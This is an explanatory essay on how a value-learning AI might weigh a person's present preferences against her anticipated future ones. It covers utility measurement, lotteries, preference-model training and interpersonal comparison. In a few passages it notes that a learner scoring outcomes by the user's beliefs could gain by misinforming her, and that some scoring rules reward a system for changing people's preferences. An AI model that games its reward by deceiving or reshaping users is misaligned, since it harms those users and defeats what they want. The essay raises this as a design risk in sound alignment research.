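# Weighing a person's present preferences against their anticipated future preferences in value learning

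## The problem that changing preferences pose for a system that learns values

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that works out what a person wants and acts on that, instead of following a fixed goal specified in advance. It gets harder when the person's wants change while the system is in use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells the assistant to disregard that and order her fast food.

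If the assistant obeys the earlier Alice, it overrules an adult about her own dinner. If it obeys the later one, the first request was pointless, since Alice made it precisely to guard against this moment. The assistant could also try to weigh the two requests against each other, which takes some idea of how much each Alice cares and how much say each should have. (Writers on such cases speak of a person's different "selves". A self is just the person at one time, with the preferences she holds at that time. Nobody has to believe that Alice is literally several people.)

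### Utility, expected utility and the fixed target

The usual way to write down what someone wants is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. Most choices have uncertain results, so decision theorists combine these numbers with probabilities. The expected utility of an act $a$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each state of the world $s$ is if the person performs the act:

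$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(a, s)$$

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and getting rejected has a utility of −10 because the effort is wasted, and not applying has a utility of 0. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, the expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than the utility of not applying, so the student should apply.

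The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary. If we double each number and add 1, applying scores 5 and staying home scores 1, but the advice is the same. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about decisions by people whose values change, compares utility with temperature. 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. So we can meaningfully say that the difference in utility between two outcomes is twice as large for someone as the difference between two others, but not that she wants one outcome four times as much as another.

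A value learner has to infer $U$ from evidence about the person. In the most ambitious version, which the post *What is ambitious value learning?* defines, the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it, in the hope of doing better for people than they could for themselves. This version assumes a single $U$ that does not change over time. The assumption is convenient because the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) takes a single reward function and adds up its values over time. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment methods mostly make the same assumption.

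More recent work finds the assumption still in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, and so miss later changes in the user or in society. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* had already taken the worry further, arguing that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so it is unclear that there is one complete utility function to find. The post's author replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to give up on the whole framework. The commenter instead suggested that a system might first learn how the person wants her life to go, and then learn her full utility function only from lives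 of that kind.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had sixty such pairs, and the same six pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This figure combines inconsistency within a session with change over days, so it is a poor estimate of how fast values shift.

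Simple models that the researchers fitted to each participant's answers in each session give better evidence of real change. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more the two models differed, which random wavering at a constant rate would not produce. Even so, some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as they went on, which could reflect either careful judgement or boredom.

### Changes that only look like changes of preference

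Noise aside, a person can reverse her choice for at least three reasons that involve no change in what she basically wants.

Alice's preference may have changed because she learned something. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived change. In their example, you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you find out that the left one is the winner, and then you want it very much, because you wanted a winning ticket all along. A fundamental change, by contrast, affects a preference that does not rest on any other preference the person has. If Alice orders fast food because her doctor has withdrawn the original diagnosis, her change is derived, and the assistant can simply use the better information without any objection from the earlier Alice.

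The distinction is less clear than the lottery case suggests, because information can also cause a fundamental change. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after getting a letter about the death of a loved one. She hasn't learned from the letter that parties were a bad means to something else she wanted. A learner therefore can't classify a change just by noticing that news arrived shortly before it.

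Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in what the person wants, but they doubt that current methods can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them also requires the designer to choose how the system scores outcomes. If it scores them by what Alice believes, it can raise its score by misinforming her. The designer might prefer to score them by how she would judge them if her beliefs were correct, but would then already be deciding whose judgement counts.

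Preferences can also appear to change when only a person's circumstances have changed. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes a diner who plans a birthday dinner at her favourite fish restaurant but would rather have steak by the time the day comes. She is a hedonist, so she ranks everything by the pleasure it gives her. Both before and after her taste shifts, she gives the same ranking of the four possible cases (fish or steak, each with a taste for fish or a taste for steak). Voorhoeve calls such rankings, which cover a person's own tastes as well as her situation, extended preferences. Since the diner's extended preferences have not changed, there is no conflict to resolve, and the steak house is the right choice.

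Stuart Armstrong's post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives more ordinary examples, such as someone who likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who wants oranges only if she has eaten apples all week. A single utility function can represent such preferences if it includes the conditions they depend on.

The hard part is finding out what a preference depends on. Armstrong imagines someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but who falsely believes today that she will still want apples. If a system asks her today what she will want tomorrow, she will give the wrong answer. He takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time. In theory, a single interview could still work if it picked up a more general preference, such as wanting to be able to follow different tastes at different times.

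Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, and it can leave the value of the reward itself unchanged. Suppose a burger is worth 6 to Alice when she eats it, and skipping it brings a benefit worth 10 a day later. If she halves the value of a reward for every day of delay, then when the burger is in front of her it counts for 6 and the benefit for 5. The ratio is the same however far ahead she plans, so her preference never reverses. If she instead divides a reward by one plus the number of days until it comes, her preference does reverse. Ten days ahead, the burger counts for 6/11, or about 0.55, and the benefit for 10/12, or about 0.83, so she resolves to skip the burger. On the day, they count for 6 and 5, so she orders it, although the value she places on each reward and her discounting rule have stayed the same.

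Alice's story fits this pattern about as well as it fits a real change of heart. Carroll and colleagues mention people who eat a donut after saying beforehand that they wouldn't want to, and warn that existing reward-learning methods tend to record such temptations as preferences. If Alice's reversal does come from discounting, the two Alices still disagree about dinner, but that explanation strengthens the case for treating the later request as a lapse.

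### Three ways of denying that there is anything to weigh

Some people think every case is like that of the fish and the steak, in which the preferences of the person's different selves don't need to be weighed against each other. Pettigrew examines three positions that imply this.

On one view, everybody has an underlying utility function that never changes. Pettigrew shows the appeal of this view with an example about ice cream. He likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate on Fridays, and on Monday a friend asks which to deliver on Friday. Obviously he should say chocolate, because he values the pleasure of taste all week and only the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. He accepts that verdict but objects to extending it to every case.

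His test case is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. The best candidate he can find for something Aneri values throughout is getting whatever she endorses at the time. The utility of her life is then a sum over its moments, each scored by her preferences at that moment.

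By that sum, Aneri has to join the police however drastically the job would change her, as long as the later fit was better. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she values now. The sum also goes wrong for Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once she finishes. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet it seems perfectly rational for her to write the book.

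A defender can answer the Chinara case by letting each self score the whole life instead of its own moment, and Pettigrew says in a footnote that he does not object to that version. But that version adds up several utility functions with equal weights, so it is already a way of aggregating them.

Economists have a version of this position. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a 1977 paper in which George Stigler and Gary Becker explained heroin addiction by a stable demand for "euphoria" and changing fashions by a stable demand for social distinction. The reply is that such a model can nearly always be built, whether or not it is true. Heroin interferes with the brain, so it would be surprising if it left all of a person's basic preferences unchanged. And the extra assumptions needed to keep tastes constant (for instance, that demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost) can be as ad hoc as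 the changes of taste they replace.

Engineers use the same idea as a modelling trick, treating the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world and making a single reward function depend on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either leaves open whose evaluation counts or, on its most natural reading, scores each moment by the preferences held at that moment. The second reading is Aneri's sum, which can reward a system for changing people. Carroll and colleagues also prove that a fixed-reward problem can always reproduce a chosen rule for combining preferences over time, but this doesn't help anyone choose the rule.

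Another position appeals to people's preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew, for example, imagines someone who would rather stay childless but would like to be the kind of person who wants to adopt. Perhaps the conflict should be resolved using the higher-order utility, which ranks the utilities a person might have. Alice's first request might express a higher-order preference, if she wanted to be someone who doesn't want burgers.

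Pettigrew has two objections to using higher-order preferences to decide which self to consult. First, they often change along with ordinary preferences, so a new parent may both want the child and be glad to want it. The same question then arises about the higher-order preferences, and appealing to a third level starts a regress. Second, he sees no reason why the higher level should take priority. If a person's wants conflict with her wants about wants, she can resolve the conflict by revising either. He grants that reflection can expose an outright inconsistency, such as circular preferences. But where someone's values are already consistent, he can't see by which standard, the old values or the new, anyone would judge that reflection had improved them. Higher-order preferences may also be inconsistent themselves. One commenter on Armstrong's post suspected that a fair amount of real human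 inconsistency would be found there.

The last position holds that there is one correct utility function, which each self tries to approximate. A person's utilities at a given time are then her best estimates, averaged over the functions she thinks might be correct. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is 20 and indifferent between becoming a soldier and remaining a civilian. She gives equal odds to two hypotheses, one on which a soldier's life is worth 9 and one on which it is worth 1. Civilian life is worth 5 on both. Her estimate for soldiering is also 5, since 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. By 30 she will be 90% sure of one hypothesis or the other, and will value soldiering at 8.2 or at 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, and their average is 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present evaluation or her expected later one. Pettigrew proves that this holds generally if a person's present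 beliefs equal her expectation of her later beliefs and she treats facts about the world as independent of facts about what is valuable.

Many people fail the first condition. Franklin, for example, favours health charities now but knows that by retirement he will favour educational ones, and he regards both views as reasonable. On this position, he should still treat his later opinion as he would a well-informed friend's, adjust his present view as much as that evidence warrants, and act on the result.

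Pettigrew finds the simplicity of a single correct utility function appealing, but he rejects the view because it requires too many facts. He accepts that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the view also requires a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. A more liberal version could allow a range of correct utility functions, but two selves whose utility functions fall within that range can still disagree.

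Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the correct function exists, it would be hard to learn in practice. A learner would have to either correct for all the biases in what people say and do, which earlier work has shown to be impossible in general, or question people in an ideal state of mind that nobody is ever in.

Even if there is no correct function to approximate, Pettigrew thinks that using only Alice's present preferences would be unfair to her earlier and later selves in a way that using her present beliefs would not. He compares those selves to a group for whom one person decides. If the members share the same values but hold different beliefs, she can listen to everyone, update her own beliefs and act on them without treating anyone unfairly, because they were all after the same truth. If the members have different values and she acts on her own values, the others have a real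 complaint.

A sceptic can reply that Alice's present utilities already reflect how much she cares about her later wishes. Pettigrew accepts that this would be right if utilities only summarised a person's choices, but he takes them to be real mental states that come before choices. A value learner that infers utilities from behaviour comes close to treating them as such a summary, so the objection is stronger against it than against Pettigrew. Even so, the learner might infer a different utility function for Alice a year later, and its designer would again have to decide which one to use.

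### What an aggregating learner has to do

Suppose, then, that the assistant tries to give both Alices their due. It has five jobs.

1. It has to measure strength. Knowing that one Alice ranks salad above a burger and the other ranks them the opposite way gives a tie and nothing more. The assistant needs to know how much each of them minds.
2. It has to align the scales. Doubling all of later Alice's utilities adds no information about her, but it doubles her pull on any sum.
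3. It has to set weights, which fix how much say each self gets. (Pettigrew's own proposal is a weighted average of the selves' utilities.)
4. It has to predict the later preferences. On the day Alice makes her first request, the later Alice isn't there to ask.
5. It has to act, by picking the option with the highest combined expected utility. What it picks may itself alter what Alice comes to want, and Carroll and colleagues built their formal framework for that case.

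## Measuring how strongly someone wants something with lotteries

If Alice picks salad over a burger, the assistant learns which she prefers but not by how much. The standard way to find out is to see what risks she will take. If she would give up a guaranteed burger for a small chance of salad and a large chance of no dinner, she must want the salad much more than the burger. Frank Ramsey built a method on this idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made it part of modern decision theory in the 1940s. It is usually called the standard gamble.

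### How the standard gamble works

Pettigrew sets the method out in a few steps.

1. Find the outcome the person wants least and the outcome she wants most.
2. Pick any two numbers $a < b$. Give the worst outcome the utility $a$ and the best outcome the utility $b$.
3. For any other outcome $o$, find the probability $p$ at which she is indifferent between getting $o$ for sure and a gamble with chance $p$ of the best outcome and chance $1-p$ of the worst.
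4. Set the utility of $o$ to the expected utility of that gamble:

$$U(o) = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

Suppose that on the day Alice asks for help with her diet, she likes salad best, then soup, then a burger, and likes going without dinner least. The assistant offers her either soup or a gamble between salad and no dinner. She keeps the soup if the chance of salad is 50%, and takes the gamble if it is 90%. By trying values in between, the assistant finds she is indifferent at 70%. For the burger, her indifference point is 40%. With $a = 0$ and $b = 100$, soup has a utility of 70 and the burger has a utility of 40.

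With $a = -10$ and $b = 10$, the same answers give soup 4 and the burger −2. The zero is arbitrary, so the minus sign doesn't mean that Alice dislikes burgers. The ratios between differences stay the same. Going from a burger to soup adds 30 on one scale and 6 on the other, while going from no dinner to a burger adds 40 and 8. On both scales, getting soup instead of a burger matters three quarters as much to her as getting a burger instead of nothing.

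The assistant can also use the numbers to predict choices it hasn't asked about. A coin flip between salad and a burger has an expected utility of (100 + 40)/2 = 70, the same as soup, so Alice should be indifferent between the coin flip and the soup. If she isn't, the measurement or the theory behind it is wrong.

For such predictions to hold in general, her preferences among gambles must meet four conditions. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences don't form cycles. For any outcome between the best and the worst, there is some chance of getting the best rather than the worst that she likes exactly as much as getting that outcome for certain. And if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't reverse that preference. Given these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces all her choices,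 and any other function that does so differs only in its zero and its unit. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls this the "signal achievement" of decision theory for her purposes, because it derives amounts from an ordering alone.

The probability $p$ can be interpreted in more than one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as objective chances, while Ramsey treated them as a person's degrees of belief. In an interview, the person's beliefs matter. If Alice suspects that the assistant will order her salad whatever the dice show, her answer to the "70%" question is about a gamble with different odds.

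### What the number means

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the risks people take show how much they want things. His example, which Pettigrew reads as autobiographical, is someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from higher education. We can be fairly sure that such a person attaches very high utility to a university education.

Pettigrew agrees, with a qualification. He thinks the strength of a desire is a real quantity in the mind with several effects. A stronger desire brings more hope when the thing looks possible and more disappointment when it falls through, and it makes a person accept worse odds. The standard gamble uses only the last of these effects, so it can give a wrong reading, as a thermometer can. For example, someone may want a thing very much and still refuse to risk much for it.

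Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a deeper objection. They were criticizing Harsanyi's claim to have derived utilitarianism from the theory of choice under risk, so they wrote about well-being rather than strength of desire, but the problem is the same. Squaring Alice's utilities, which run from 0 to 1, lowers soup from 0.7 to 0.49 and the burger from 0.4 to 0.16, and leaves salad at 1 and no dinner at 0. The four options stay in the same order, but the step from the burger to soup (0.33) is now about twice the step from no dinner to the burger (0.16), when before it was three quarters as big.

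Simple averaging predicts Alice's choices among gambles only if we use the original numbers. Sen and Weymark ask why this should make those numbers the right measure of how good the dinners are for her. Perhaps her real strengths of desire are 0.49 and 0.16, and she gave 70% and 40% as her indifference points because she dislikes gambling.

Sen held that he could judge gaps in welfare by introspection, without lotteries. Harsanyi replied that if we would use the lottery numbers to choose policies anyway, refusing to call them a measure of welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without looking at it closely, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it.

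In reply, John Broome argued that a person's ordering of gambles doesn't fully describe her preferences. A full description also includes the operation that mixes outcomes into gambles, which he thinks determines how much more she wants one outcome than another. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of the theory. But he finds no compelling reason in it to favor the lottery scale over others, and he shows that another of Broome's proposals relies on facts about strength of preference that expected utility theory doesn't contain.

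Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we decide whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. She tentatively thinks that talk of amounts of well-being was just as unsettled before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi was not confused when he adopted the lottery scale, because he was making a loose term precise. She adds that rival scales are surprisingly hard to specify. One could count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, or hope that neuroscientists find a natural unit such as a firing rate. Both approaches assume that only happiness matters, and counting also requires a finite number of steps.

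This is a good defence of the lottery scale as a convention, but it leaves a difficulty for Alice's assistant, which needs numbers for two selves. If later Alice is just more cautious, she will demand better odds before she gives up any middling dinner, and the convention will count this as a stronger desire for middling dinners. And if Pettigrew is right that strength of desire also shows up in hope and disappointment, the lottery number can misstate how strong a desire is. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* avoids that problem by claiming less. It calls the number a "decision utility" and holds that distributing it among people distributes power, not welfare.

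### How attitudes to risk distort the measurement

Health researchers have used the standard gamble to measure the quality of life with a disease. A patient compares living with her condition to a treatment that has a chance $p$ of restoring full health and otherwise kills her. In the time trade-off, which involves no risk, she says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in her condition. If she says seven, the condition scores 0.7.

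The two scores would match if both methods measured only how much she minds the condition, but the gamble usually gives the higher score. Suppose the condition is really worth 0.7 to her. People often give a large probability less weight than it deserves, and if a 90% chance moves her only as much as a 70% chance should, she will accept the gamble only when the chance reaches 90%, and the condition will score 0.9. With the time trade-off, if she counts each year 10% less than the year before it, ten years in her condition are worth about 5.8 healthy years to her, and the score is 0.58. The time trade-off removes the effect of risk but adds the effect of discounting, which is not much of an improvement for a system that has to compare a person's present and future selves.

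Prospect theory, a descriptive account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, includes this misweighting of probabilities. It also includes loss aversion, which affects the standard gamble because the person may treat the sure outcome as her starting point and see the gamble as a possible gain against a possible loss. If losses count twice as much as gains and the sure outcome is worth 0.5, she is indifferent when $p \times 0.5 = 2 \times (1-p) \times 0.5$, which gives $p = 2/3$, so the method would record a value of about 0.67 instead of 0.5.

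Distortions of this kind also make lottery measurements inconsistent with one another. In *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpinan and colleagues (2007) measured health utilities with five methods to see how far prospect theory and some other alternatives to expected utility could remove the inconsistencies.

The most encouraging result for the lottery method concerns money. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) derived people's utility of money from their choices among gambles, and separately from their introspective judgements of how strongly they preferred one amount to another. The gamble data were inconsistent under expected utility, but prospect theory gave a single utility scale for the gambles that agreed well with the introspective judgements.

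This is evidence that lottery numbers reflect more than taste for risk. But the agreement appeared only after the correction, so the raw indifference point is a poor measure of how strongly someone wants something. The result also concerns money, which people have a lot of practice comparing. The same agreement would be more surprising for careers or having children.

If the assistant knows Alice's probability weighting function $w$, it can correct for it by scoring an outcome at $w(p)$ instead of $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1 (leaving loss aversion aside). But it has to estimate $w$ for each self. The trade-off method of Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe avoids this step because it is robust to probability weighting (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007, *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*).

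The trade-off method compares gambles with gambles and keeps the probabilities fixed. Suppose Alice is indifferent between these two coin flips:

- \$112 on heads and \$10 on tails
- \$100 on heads and \$20 on tails

So for her, the extra \$12 on heads exactly makes up for the \$10 she loses on tails. Next, suppose she is indifferent between \$126 on heads with \$10 on tails and \$112 on heads with \$20 on tails. Write $\pi$ for the weight she gives to heads and $\rho$ for the weight she gives to tails. Then

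$$\pi\,[u(112) - u(100)] = \rho\,[u(20) - u(10)] = \pi\,[u(126) - u(112)]$$

The weight $\pi$ cancels, however distorted it is, so going from \$100 to \$112 is worth as much to her as going from \$112 to \$126. However, the method needs outcomes that can vary in small steps, as money and years of life can. It doesn't work for Aneri being a police officer, because that outcome can't be increased slightly.

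### Gambles paid now and gambles paid later

Even a well-corrected gamble can produce different measurements depending on when it pays out. Noussair and Wu (2006), in *Risk aversion in the present and the future*, tested this with students at Emory University. Each student made ten choices between a safe option that paid \$10 or \$8 and a risky one that paid \$19.25 or \$0.50. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout takes the safe option four times before switching, while a more cautious person switches later.

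In the main experiment, 44 students filled in the sheet twice, first for a draw and payment that same day and then for a draw and payment three months later. Dice rolls determined which row from each sheet was played for real money. Seventeen students made more safe choices for the immediate gamble, four made more for the delayed one, and 23 made the same number for both. If the two directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would be rare (p = 0.007).

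The students might have discounted the later money so heavily that they hardly cared about the risk. To test this, Noussair and Wu doubled the stakes for a payment two months away and gave this version to ten students. Three were still more cautious about the immediate gamble, and one was more cautious about the delayed gamble. To test whether immediate payment was a special case, they had 19 students compare a gamble paid the next day with one paid two months after that. Five were more cautious about the earlier gamble and none about the later one.

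The effect is weaker than the headline split suggests. Going by the individual choices Noussair and Wu list, the average number of safe choices in the main experiment fell only from 5.43 to 5.20. A few students moved a long way in the opposite direction, including one who went from three safe choices to nine. The ten students in the double-stakes session also compared an immediate gamble with one at the same stakes two months and a day later, and two moved in each direction. The main experiment also always presented the sheets in the same order, although Noussair and Wu cite evidence that people tend to be more cautious in a second round of choices, which would hide the effect.

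Still, a modest effect can mislead a learner. Suppose Alice is indifferent between soup and an 80% chance of salad tonight, but for a dinner three months away she is indifferent at 70%. If the assistant reads these answers as utilities, it will conclude that she expects to care less about soup, when she may just be more willing to take risks when the payout is further away. Participants in the experiment only answered as their present selves about later payouts, so we can't tell from it how a later self would answer. But the effect is a reason to keep the delay between question and payout the same when the assistant compares two selves.

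### How language-model training infers strength

Developers who train language models on human preferences have mostly avoided asking about strength at all. The usual data consist of judgements that one answer is better than another, and training turns these into numerical scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, the model assumes that the chance of a person choosing $y_2$ over $y_1$ is

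$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_1) - r(y_2)}}$$

Under Bradley-Terry, $y_2$ is one point better than the alternative if people choose it about 73% of the time, and three points better if they choose it about 95% of the time. The standard gamble measures the strength of a preference by how much risk someone would accept to satisfy it, whereas Bradley-Terry measures it by how consistently people choose the option they prefer despite random variation in their choices.

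Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that how consistently people prefer one answer to another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry gives these two improvements the same size. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so nobody directly observes how often people prefer one to the other.

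People often give different answers when asked the same moral question twice, as the kidney study showed. If Alice's answers vary more in December than in June, a Bradley-Terry learner will estimate that all her preferences are weaker in December, even if she cares just as much as before.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always pick the best model from bare comparisons. In their proof, one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical data, so any method would choose the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them. The two Alices are tied in the same way, with selves in place of prompts.

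Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model directly from comparisons, to fit the stated amounts.

In the cleanest test, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which whole model they preferred. Training on payments favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a second experiment, which used simulated preferences of known strength, the payment-style method reached a 50% higher average score. No human had to report those strengths, so this result shows the benefit of perfect information about them.

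The results with real labels and full training were more modest. The new method ranked the right answer higher 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by what labellers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method did worse on matters of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, as one would expect if it gives more weight to things people care about more. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of answers judged against GPT-4's, its win rate was 5.9%, up from 3.8%.

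So people can report something useful about strength with little extra effort. But using money introduces a confound, because the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a labeller. If Alice gets a raise, she may offer twice as much for the same salad. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum mention ratings inferred from lottery choices as a topic for future work.

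### Whose strength the gamble measures

It is tempting to put both Alices into one gamble. The assistant could describe a year of salads, which present Alice favours, and a year of burgers, which later Alice will favour, and then offer present Alice a compromise with burgers at weekends. Suppose she is indifferent between the compromise and a gamble with a 60% chance of the salad year and a 40% chance of the burger year. This looks like a way to weigh one self's preference against the other's. But write out what the answer means, with $U_1$ for present Alice's utility:

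$$U_1(\text{compromise}) = 0.4\,U_1(\text{burgers}) + 0.6\,U_1(\text{salads})$$

The gamble measures how much present Alice minds a year that goes the way her later self would like. It doesn't use later Alice's utility function. Later Alice might be mildly fond of burgers or miserable without them, and present Alice could give the same answer in both cases.

Present Alice may care about what her later self wants, and then her answer will depend on how strong she expects those wants to be. The assistant still can't recover that strength from her answers. Suppose the burger year is worth $c \times s$ to her, where $s$ is her guess, possibly wrong, at how strongly later Alice will want it, and $c$ is how much she cares about satisfying that want. The burger year is worth 2 if $s = 4$ and $c = 0.5$, and also if $s = 8$ and $c = 0.25$, so in both cases Alice will give the same answer to every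 gamble the assistant can construct from these outcomes.

Voorhoeve has an example in which the two assessments come apart. Paul has an artist's preferences and may acquire a banker's. His present gambles put life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3, on a scale from the worst to the best life he can imagine among the options. If he became that banker, he might put the same life at 1. No gamble offered to Paul the artist would reveal the 1, because it depends on how Paul the banker would choose. (Gambles over ways of being, like these, raise questions of their own.)

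The assistant therefore needs later Alice's own choices between gambles, or a prediction of them. Even perfect answers from both present and later Alice would leave it with two unconnected scales. Greaves and Lederman (2016) make this point about different people in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. Lotteries can arguably tell us how one person's gains compare with her other gains, but separate rankings, even of lotteries, have no obvious structure linking one person's gains to another's. The same problem arises when the assistant asks each of Alice's two selves about her own outcomes. It could learn that for later Alice the step from salad to soup is half as big as the step from soup to a burger, and still not know whether either step matters more to her than the choice of dinner matters to present Alice.

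## Putting present and future preferences on one scale

Suppose the assistant is helping Alice buy a home that she will live in for decades. At the moment she would like a flat in the city best and a farm least. The assistant expects that in ten years she will feel the other way round, whichever home she buys. It has run the standard gamble with present Alice and has a good prediction of how later Alice would answer:

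| | City flat | Small town | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Later Alice | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total, with later Alice's scale multiplied by $k$ | $1$ | $0.6 + 0.7k$ | $k$ |

One unit on later Alice's scale is worth $k$ units on present Alice's scale. The flat beats the town house if $1 > 0.6 + 0.7k$, which means $k$ is below 4/7 (about 0.57). The town house beats the farm if $0.6 + 0.7k > k$, which means $k$ is below 2. So the assistant should buy the flat if $k$ is below 4/7, the town house if it is between 4/7 and 2, and the farm if it is above 2. Both selves have an equal say here, so the choice depends only on how their units compare.

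As with dinner, the assistant can't learn $k$ from the choices that either self makes on her own between gambles, because multiplying all of later Alice's utilities by $k$ changes none of her choices.

Pettigrew compares adding up such numbers to averaging the Earth's temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. Economists have long known this problem as interpersonal utility comparison. Pettigrew credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising it for the selves of one person, in 2015. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* cites Briggs for the similarity between comparing one person's selves and comparing different people, since both require comparing values between minds that have no access to each other.

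### Giving every self the same best and worst

The simplest proposal is the zero-one rule, which gives every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and best outcome a utility of 1. Someone might defend it as part of what utility means, so that any two people's worst outcomes are by definition equally bad for them. The ratings in the table already run from 0 to 1, so $k$ is 1. The town scores highest with 1.3, and the other two options score 1 each.

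Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying things that could happen to him and the people he loves. Each new worst outcome becomes the bottom of his scale, which moves everything else up. His utility for a lemon ice cream therefore rises, although he likes it no better than before. Kimmy, who imagines ever more wonderful outcomes, has the opposite problem.

The same thing could decide where Alice lives. Suppose later Alice has started thinking about war, which present Alice never does. She is indifferent between the flat for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of the farm and a 10% chance of living in a war zone. With the war zone at 0, the flat moves up to 0.9 and the town to 0.97, while the farm stays at 1. The gaps between the three homes shrink to a tenth of their size. This in effect lowers $k$ from 1 to 0.1, so the flat wins, even though later Alice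 minds living in a flat exactly as much as she did before.

Some evidence suggests that people do rate their lives this way. After a calamity, some people report lower well-being at first and then return to about their earlier level, perhaps because they now compare their situation with much worse ones. Pettigrew replies that this evidence concerns the numbers people report. He finds it much less plausible that someone values her actual situation more because she has imagined a worse one.

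The assistant could exclude the nightmares by applying the rule only to the three homes on offer. But it would then be assuming that the choice between flat and farm matters equally to both Alices, and whether it does is what the assistant was trying to find out.

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, sees a problem in principle with using one scale. In his example, Simone is deciding whether to have a child, and whatever she chooses, she will later strongly prefer it to the alternative. Scoring each possible future from 0 to 1 by how well it would satisfy her preferences overall may not make the two comparable, because satisfaction is relative to a range of options, and that range can differ between Simone the mother and Simone without children. Baumann concludes that in many big decisions neither option is better for the person.

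The zero-one rule is also biased against change, as the case of Aneri shows. Pettigrew supposes that, on a common scale, she currently gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work a utility of 5. If she joined the police, her values would shift, and she would then give police work 10 and conservation 1. If she chose conservation, her values would stay as they are. Write $\alpha$ for the weight of her present self and $1-\alpha$ for the weight of her future self. Conservation then scores 5 whatever the weights, and police work scores

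$$3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$$

So she should join the police if $\alpha$ is less than 5/7. Under the zero-one rule, conservation gets 1 from her present self and 1 from the future self who chose it, so it scores 1, the maximum. Police work gets 0 from her present self and 1 from the police officer, so it scores $1-\alpha$. By this rule, Aneri should stay in conservation if her present self has any weight, however much she would love being a police officer. The rule gives the same result whenever a person's present favourite would leave her values unchanged.

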